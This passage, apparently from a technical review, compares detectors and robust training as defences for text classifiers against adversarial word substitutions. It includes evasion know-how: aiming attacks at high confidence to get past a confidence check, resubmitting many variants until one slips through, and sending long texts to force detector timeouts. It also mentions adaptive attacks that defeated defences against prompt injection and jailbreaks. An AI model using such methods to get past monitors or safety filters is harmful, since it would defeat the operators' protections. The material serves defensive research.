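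FGWS's frequency table also goes out of date as language changes. Until someone updates it, FGWS treats a new product name as a rare word and may replace it with a more common one. New attacks can require new training data, so an operator of a detector such as GPS should budget for generating attacked texts each time the detector is retrained.

Tokenisers, the programs that split text into the pieces a model processes, can also cause mistakes. RTD-Guard's discriminator converts text to lower case, while the protected classifier may distinguish capitals. Zhu and colleagues therefore restore the original capitals before querying the classifier with the masked text. Otherwise, the missing capitals could change the classifier's confidence and cause a false alarm.

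The detector must also put its masks in the right place. In Zhu and colleagues' example, the discriminator split "leiter" into two pieces and masked only the first, but another tokeniser might keep the word whole. BERT and RoBERTa use different strings as their mask tokens, so a detector that inserts the wrong one adds a meaningless word instead of hiding one. Similarly, if the detector has a shorter length limit than the classifier, it won't check everything the classifier reads in a long text.

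### When the detector fails or runs out of time

A detector can crash, lose its connection or take too long, and the operator must decide in advance whether to let the text through when that happens. Engineers say that a system that lets the text through "fails open" and one that blocks it "fails closed".

A service that fails closed stops working whenever its detector is unavailable. If that happens 0.1% of the time, it adds about 43 minutes of downtime a month. A service that fails open keeps running, but its classifier is unprotected until the detector recovers.

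The base rate also affects what a service should do when its detector fails. Suppose the detector is down for an hour in a service that handles a million texts a day, of which one in a thousand is adversarial. If the service fails open, about 42 adversarial texts reach the classifier unchecked. If it fails closed, it blocks those and about 41,600 clean ones. Blocking is better only if letting an adversarial text through does more than 999 times as much harm as blocking a clean one. A film review site should probably fail open, while an agent about to send money should wait. Many services can instead hold texts in a queue until the detector returns.

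This calculation assumes that attacks arrive at their usual rate, but attackers who notice the failure may send more. They may also be able to cause the failure by sending a very long text, because WDR's computation grows about fourfold when a text doubles in length and could exceed the time limit. Capping text length removes most of that risk, and a detector that needs a fixed number of queries is less exposed to it.

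The time limit must also suit the detector. VoteTRANS takes far longer to check clean reviews than adversarial ones, so if the system blocks any text whose check times out, a short limit would block mostly clean reviews.

### The detector as a target

Adding a detector gives attackers a second model to mislead. Mosca and colleagues write that the WDR detector "is itself a learning algorithm", and that nobody can be certain which patterns it has learned. Attackers can benefit from false alarms as well as missed attacks. Rusert showed that a text can trigger a detector even when the classifier labels it correctly. Such false alarms waste moderators' time and erode their trust in the detector.

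As a first defence, Rusert proposes a confidence check, which cancels the detector's alarm if the classifier's confidence in its label is above a limit $C$. An ordinary attack usually stops just after the label changes, when confidence is still low, whereas a text that only targets the detector leaves the classifier confident. The check needs no retraining or further queries.

Rusert found that a limit of about 0.9 worked best on AG's News. With FGWS as the detector, the system correctly passed 82.6% of these deceptive texts, up from 34.9%, but caught 88.9% of PWWS attacks, down from 96.8%. Because classifiers are confident about most clean texts, the check would probably also cancel many ordinary false alarms, which could be its greater benefit in a service with few attacks.

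The check misses every attack that leaves the classifier confident in a wrong label. BERT was 100% confident when the word "spotless" made it label a favourable review negative, so the check would have cancelled a correct alarm. Attackers who know about the check can aim for high confidence. In Yoo and colleagues' test on RoBERTa, an attack that did so needed only about a quarter more queries.

Retraining helped less. After Rusert trained WDR on the deceptive texts, it still judged at most 16.4% of new ones correctly.

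Tests that alter only one class of text can miss this kind of failure. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) examines nine detectors of AI-written text. Most earlier studies had altered only the AI-written texts and compared them with unaltered human ones. When both kinds received the same alterations, apparent improvements in detection disappeared, and some detectors misclassified up to 100% of the altered human texts. Inserting invisible characters alone made detectors flag up to 98% of human documents.

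Tests of adversarial-text detectors usually compare attacked texts only with clean originals. A detector could score well in such a test by flagging any unusual edit. Ordinary users also make typing errors and paste text with stray characters, so a fair test should include unattacked texts with harmless changes like these.

### Why fixed attacks overstate protection

Most of the detection rates in the preceding sections come from tests using attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. These attacks usually leave a text close to the boundary between two labels. WDR, UAPAD and the sharpness detector use that closeness to detect attacks, so the tests favour them.

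An attacker who can observe the detector's decisions can also keep trying. Suppose the detector misses 2.5% of attacks and each new version of a text has an independent chance of getting through. The chance that at least one of $n$ versions does is

$$1 - 0.975^{\,n}$$

A detection rate of 97.5% is the chance of catching one attempt. If attempts were independent, an attacker who submitted 28 versions of a text would have a better than 50% chance of getting at least one past the detector, and 100 versions would raise that chance to 92%. Versions of one text resemble each other, so the real figures would differ, but TextFooler makes over 1,000 queries for an average IMDB review. Limiting how often an account can submit text, and not revealing whether the detector or the classifier rejected it, would slow this kind of repeated attack.

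Mosca and colleagues made adaptive attacks a priority for future work and expected new attacks that would not rely on a few words. Four years later, Zhu and colleagues also tested RTD-Guard only on fixed attacks. Results from adaptive tests vary. WDR and VoteTRANS held up well against a standard attack program that had to fool both models, but Liu and colleagues found that their own filter, CAD, performed clearly worse under adaptive attacks. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) summarises two studies in which adaptive attacks defeated eight published defences against prompt injection and twelve against jailbreaks.

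A useful adaptive test would let the attacker query the classifier and the detector together and search for texts that fool both. It would fix the false positive rate at a level the operator could tolerate, and measure how many attacks succeed as the number of permitted queries grows. It should also cover attackers who try to cause false alarms. As Fomin points out, doing well on unfamiliar data is no evidence of resistance to an attacker who adapts, so an operator needs to test for both.

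## Training a robust model instead of adding a component

A detector adds computation for every text the service processes. Robust training makes training longer, but most of the added computation usually comes before the classifier goes into service. The finished classifier then typically runs once per text, and the operator has no threshold to set or second network to maintain. However, some robust training methods lower accuracy on clean text.

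### Attacked texts and disturbed word vectors

The simplest form of adversarial training needs only an attack program. The developer uses it to alter the training texts, gives the altered versions the same labels as the originals, and trains the classifier on both.

Generating the altered versions can take far more computation than the training. Fine-tuning BERT on the 25,000 IMDB training reviews for four epochs (rounds through the data) takes about as much computation as 300,000 forward passes, counting each backward pass as two forward passes. At 1,134 queries per review, TextFooler would need about 28 million forward passes to alter every review once.

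Adding more attacked text also has diminishing returns. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, added one to four attacked versions of each SST-2 training sentence to the training data. BERT became more robust at first, but the gains levelled off at three or four versions.

Other methods disturb the vectors that represent the words and leave the words alone. If $X$ stands for a text's word vectors, $y$ for its label and $\theta$ for the model's parameters, training aims for

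$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The inner part searches for the disturbance $\delta$, no larger than $\epsilon$, that raises the loss $L$ the most, and the outer part adjusts the model to withstand it. As in the sharpness detector, the search takes small gradient steps, each requiring a forward and a backward pass. Wang and colleagues found that, with five steps, training with PGD, the standard version, took 3.3 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, and training with a variant called FreeLB took 2.6 times as long. Neither method slowed the finished classifier.

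### The TextDefender benchmark of 2021

*Searching for an Effective Defender* introduced the TextDefender software and used it to compare eleven defences on BERT. The attacks could choose from at most 50 substitutes per word and change at most 30% of the words in a news item or 10% in a film review. These are some of the accuracies, in percent, without an attack and under TextFooler:

| Training | AG's News, clean | AG's News, attacked | IMDB, clean | IMDB, attacked |
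|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.5 | 19.1 | 92.1 | 10.3 |
| Attacked texts added | 94.4 | 38.6 | 91.9 | 19.0 |
| PGD | 94.7 | 24.8 | 93.2 | 26.0 |
| FreeLB | 94.7 | 31.6 | 93.0 | 29.4 |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1 | 51.5 | 93.2 | 45.3 |
| SAFER | 94.3 | 31.8 | 91.5 | 39.5 |
| RanMASK | 91.7 | 37.9 | 92.3 | 22.0 |

FreeLB++, which the benchmark's own team developed, removes the limit $\epsilon$ and takes more steps, so training covers larger disturbances. It more than doubled BERT's accuracy under attack on both datasets and slightly improved its clean accuracy. But it scored 41.8% against BERT-Attack on AG's News, below FreeLB's 43.9% and RanMASK's 49.5%.

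Clean accuracy peaked at five steps, but FreeLB++ was most accurate under attack at 30. If training time is proportional to the number of steps, 30 steps would take about 16 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning.

SAFER and RanMASK also add computation at run time, because they combine the classifier's outputs for many random variants of each text. The benchmark used 16 variants per review and 100 per news item. For a 44-word news item, 100 passes is more than twice as many as WDR needs.

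In the benchmark, the accuracy of SAFER and two other defences against TextFooler on AG's News rose by 11 to 16 points when they could use the attacker's synonym set. Access to the attacker's synonyms may also have improved SEM's early results.

### Certified training with interval bounds

A classifier can withstand every attack in a test and still misclassify a text that uses different synonyms. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) sought a guarantee of robustness to all permitted substitutions. The median IMDB review has $10^{31}$ variants, too many for any program to try.

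Interval bound propagation (IBP) calculates a range that contains the outputs for all of them. Let $\phi(w)_j$ be number $j$ in the vector for word $w$, and let $S(x,i)$ contain the word at position $i$ and its permitted substitutes. The program records the lowest and highest values:

$$\ell_{ij} = \min_{w\in S(x,i)} \phi(w)_j \qquad u_{ij} = \max_{w\in S(x,i)} \phi(w)_j$$

It then calculates the range of possible values in each layer from the ranges in the previous layer. For example, a tiny classifier might compute $2a - b$ and label a review positive when the result is above zero. If substitutions can only move $a$ between 0.2 and 0.5 and $b$ between 0.1 and 0.3, the result lies between 0.1 and 0.9, so no combination of substitutions can change the label.

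The developer trains the network to minimise a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and the highest loss in the final range. Each epoch takes two to four times as long as in ordinary training. For a convolutional network on IMDB, Jia and colleagues could guarantee the correct label for 74.2% of reviews, whatever permitted substitutes an attacker chose. The network's measured accuracy under the genetic attack was only slightly higher, at 75.0%.

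Training for the guarantee reduced the network's accuracy on unaltered text from 89% to 81%. On SNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, a simpler network dropped from 83% to 79%. The ranges used to establish the guarantee also include combinations of values that no real word produces, and this excess can build up over long computations. For an LSTM, the guarantee covered only 63.0% of reviews. It also applies only to the listed substitutes, so it doesn't cover inserted words or synonyms from another thesaurus.

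Jia and colleagues also considered giving linked neighbours the same code. This would have protected against every listed substitution without special training, but 19,122 of the 50,000 words would have shared one code, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". SEM avoids such a large group by giving some neighbours different codes, so it offers no guarantee.

### Newer comparisons, from 2025 and 2026

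Bouri and Saoud proposed a faster way to limit a network's sensitivity during training. Their Growth Bound Matrix (GBM) contains an upper limit on how fast each output can change with each input, and training penalises the sum of these limits. On IMDB, an epoch for a Bi-LSTM took 25 seconds with GBM and 4 minutes 53 seconds with interval bound propagation (IBP). For a convolutional network, an epoch took 2 seconds with GBM and 5 seconds with IBP.

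*S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, June 2026) added a penalty on how quickly the sensitivity itself changes. It compares several forms of robust training with SEM, an added component, under the same attacks. The table shows the convolutional network's accuracy in percent, without an attack and under PWWS. ATFL is a form of adversarial training that uses gradients to generate its attacks quickly.

| Defence | IMDB, clean | IMDB, attacked | Yahoo! Answers, clean | Yahoo! Answers, attacked |
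|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.7 | 0.6 | 72.6 | 6.8 |
| SEM | 87.6 | 62.2 | 70.1 | 53.8 |
| IBP | 81.7 | 75.9 | 63.1 | 54.9 |
| ATFL | 85.0 | 63.6 | 72.5 | 62.5 |
| GBM | 90.2 | 76.3 | 72.8 | 66.2 |
| S-GBT | 79.4 | 80.3 | 63.3 | 88.6 |

GBM is 12 to 14 points more accurate than SEM under attack and keeps more clean accuracy. S-GBT appears to do better still, but its accuracy under attack is higher than its clean accuracy, which is possible because Bouri and colleagues attacked only texts that the model had classified correctly.

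As a share of all texts, S-GBT's 88.6% on Yahoo! Answers is about 56% (88.6% of 63.3%), and its 80.3% on IMDB is about 64%. The GBM figures match those in the 2025 paper, which describes its test texts only as a random sample. If the GBM figures are shares of all texts, S-GBT protects the network less well than GBM and lowers its clean accuracy by 9 to 11 points.

Both papers also call some of these results "certified robust accuracy", but the results come from attack programs, which can only give an upper limit on the accuracy a developer could guarantee.

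Evidence for BERT is harder to interpret. Bouri and Saoud report 90.6% accuracy under TextFooler on IMDB for GBM, compared with 45.3% for FreeLB++. But most of the competing figures match those from the 2021 benchmark, which had its own limits on the attacks, so different attack settings may account for some of the gap.

### PURE: a module inside the model

Wang and colleagues' own defence, PURE, is an added component, but the developer has to build it into the classifier before fine-tuning. In BERT's last layer, a few directions dominate a text's token vectors, and the vectors of very common words tend to line up with them. Wang and colleagues suspect that attackers exploit these directions, so PURE removes the strongest one from each text's token vectors.

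Let $X$ be a table with one row of numbers per token, and let $v_1$ be the direction along which these rows are largest overall (their top principal component). PURE subtracts each token's share of that direction:

$$X \leftarrow X - (Xv_1)v_1^\top$$

For example, if a text has two tokens with vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1), the dominant direction is (1, 0). Removing it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), so only the part that differs between the tokens remains.

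PURE finds $v_1$ with a randomised form of singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a table of numbers into its main directions. An attention step then relates the tokens to one another, and the model averages the results into one vector for the text. Neither addition has trained parameters, and the developer fine-tunes the model as usual.

These are BERT's accuracies in percent on eight datasets. "Best other" is the highest accuracy under attack among nine other defences, or among two for SIQA and CSQA.

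| Dataset | Clean, ordinary | Clean, PURE | TextFooler, ordinary | TextFooler, PURE | TextFooler, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 92.1 | 90.9 | 6.3 | 30.4 | 18.1 |
| MR (film reviews) | 85.6 | 85.6 | 5.4 | 25.9 | 15.4 |
| CR (product reviews) | 92.3 | 88.8 | 4.0 | 37.2 | 15.2 |
| SUBJ (fact or opinion) | 97.4 | 96.8 | 25.3 | 67.9 | 50.3 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 84.4 | 82.2 | 2.3 | 17.2 | 22.0 |
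| SICK (sentence pairs) | 86.9 | 84.3 | 20.8 | 38.7 | 37.2 |
| SIQA (common sense) | 61.5 | 59.6 | 3.7 | 11.6 | 4.0 |
| CSQA (common sense) | 57.2 | 56.0 | 3.3 | 7.6 | 4.8 |

PURE scores highest under attack on seven of the eight datasets and loses at most 3.5 points of clean accuracy. But its accuracy under attack exceeds 40% only on SUBJ. The comparison leaves out FreeLB++, the strongest method in the 2021 benchmark, so it doesn't show that PURE beats the best adversarial training.

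Removing the direction provides only part of the protection. On SST-2, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 6.3% to 10.3% with the removal step alone, to 16.1% with the attention step alone, and to 30.4% with both.

Replacing the randomized decomposition with an exact one lowered accuracy on MRPC from 17.2% to 3.9%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the random variation makes the model harder to attack. If so, an attacker might weaken this defense by averaging over repeated queries, as with Random Substitution Encoding.

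On MRPC, PURE multiplied training time by 1.2 and the time per text by 1.1. With the exact decomposition, these factors were 1.9 and 1.5. PURE therefore adds a little computation for every text, but much less than RTD-Guard does.

PURE did little to protect Qwen2.5, a newer model that generates text. Accuracy under TextFooler rose from 5.7% to 9.1%, but accuracy under PWWS did not change. Removing three directions raised accuracy under TextFooler to 13.2%. All the models tested had fewer than a billion parameters.

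### When extra training pays for itself

If robust training takes $T$ extra seconds of machine time and a detector adds $c$ seconds per text, the two have used the same amount of time after

$$N = \frac{T}{c}$$

texts. One extra day of training on one graphics card is 86,400 seconds. RTD-Guard added 10.8 milliseconds to each news item in Zhu and colleagues' test, so it would use up that day after 8 million texts. WDR, at 153.5 milliseconds, would do so after about 560,000. A service that handles a million texts a day would reach these points after eight days with RTD-Guard and about 13 hours with WDR. At 3,000 texts a day, RTD-Guard would take more than seven years.

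A full day may be too much for a small training set. Ordinary fine-tuning on $D$ texts for $E$ epochs costs about $3DE$ forward passes. If robust training takes $m$ times as long and a detector adds the equivalent of $r$ passes per text, the break-even point is

$$N = \frac{3DE(m-1)}{r}$$

For IMDB, with four epochs and PGD's factor of 3.3, the extra training takes the equivalent of about 690,000 classifier passes. RTD-Guard adds the time of about three passes per review, so it would reach that total after about 230,000 reviews, if the ratio is the same for longer texts. WDR adds 161 passes to a median review and would reach the total after about 4,300 reviews. Yahoo! Answers has 1.4 million training texts, which raises RTD-Guard's break-even point to about 13 million texts.

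Tuning and retraining raise these numbers. Wang and colleagues tried three batch sizes and three learning rates, and a developer who tests all nine combinations runs the extra training nine times. Each later retraining adds to the total.

### What the estimate leaves out

The break-even point compares only machine time, not how well each defence works. The test results can't show which defence is stronger either, because the attacks were set up differently. RTD-Guard caught 97.5% of TextFooler's attacks on AG's News, but it faced only texts made to fool an unprotected classifier. TextFooler could query the FreeLB++ model throughout its search, and that model still lost almost half of its accuracy.

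Robust training makes the most sense when an operator owns the classifier, handles many texts and sees few attacks. It produces no alarms for staff to review, and reviewing alarms can cost far more than a day of training on a graphics card. It also leaves attackers no separate detector to mislead. One robust training method, FreeLB++, slightly improved accuracy on clean text.

An added component has the advantage when the operator can't change the model. A company that reaches its classifier only through an interface can't use PURE or train on disturbed word vectors, but it can still add a detector that needs only the model's scores.

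A detector can also alert the operator to an attack, whereas a robust model returns a label with no warning, whether or not it resists the attack. The operator can change the detector's threshold or add a new detector without retraining the classifier.
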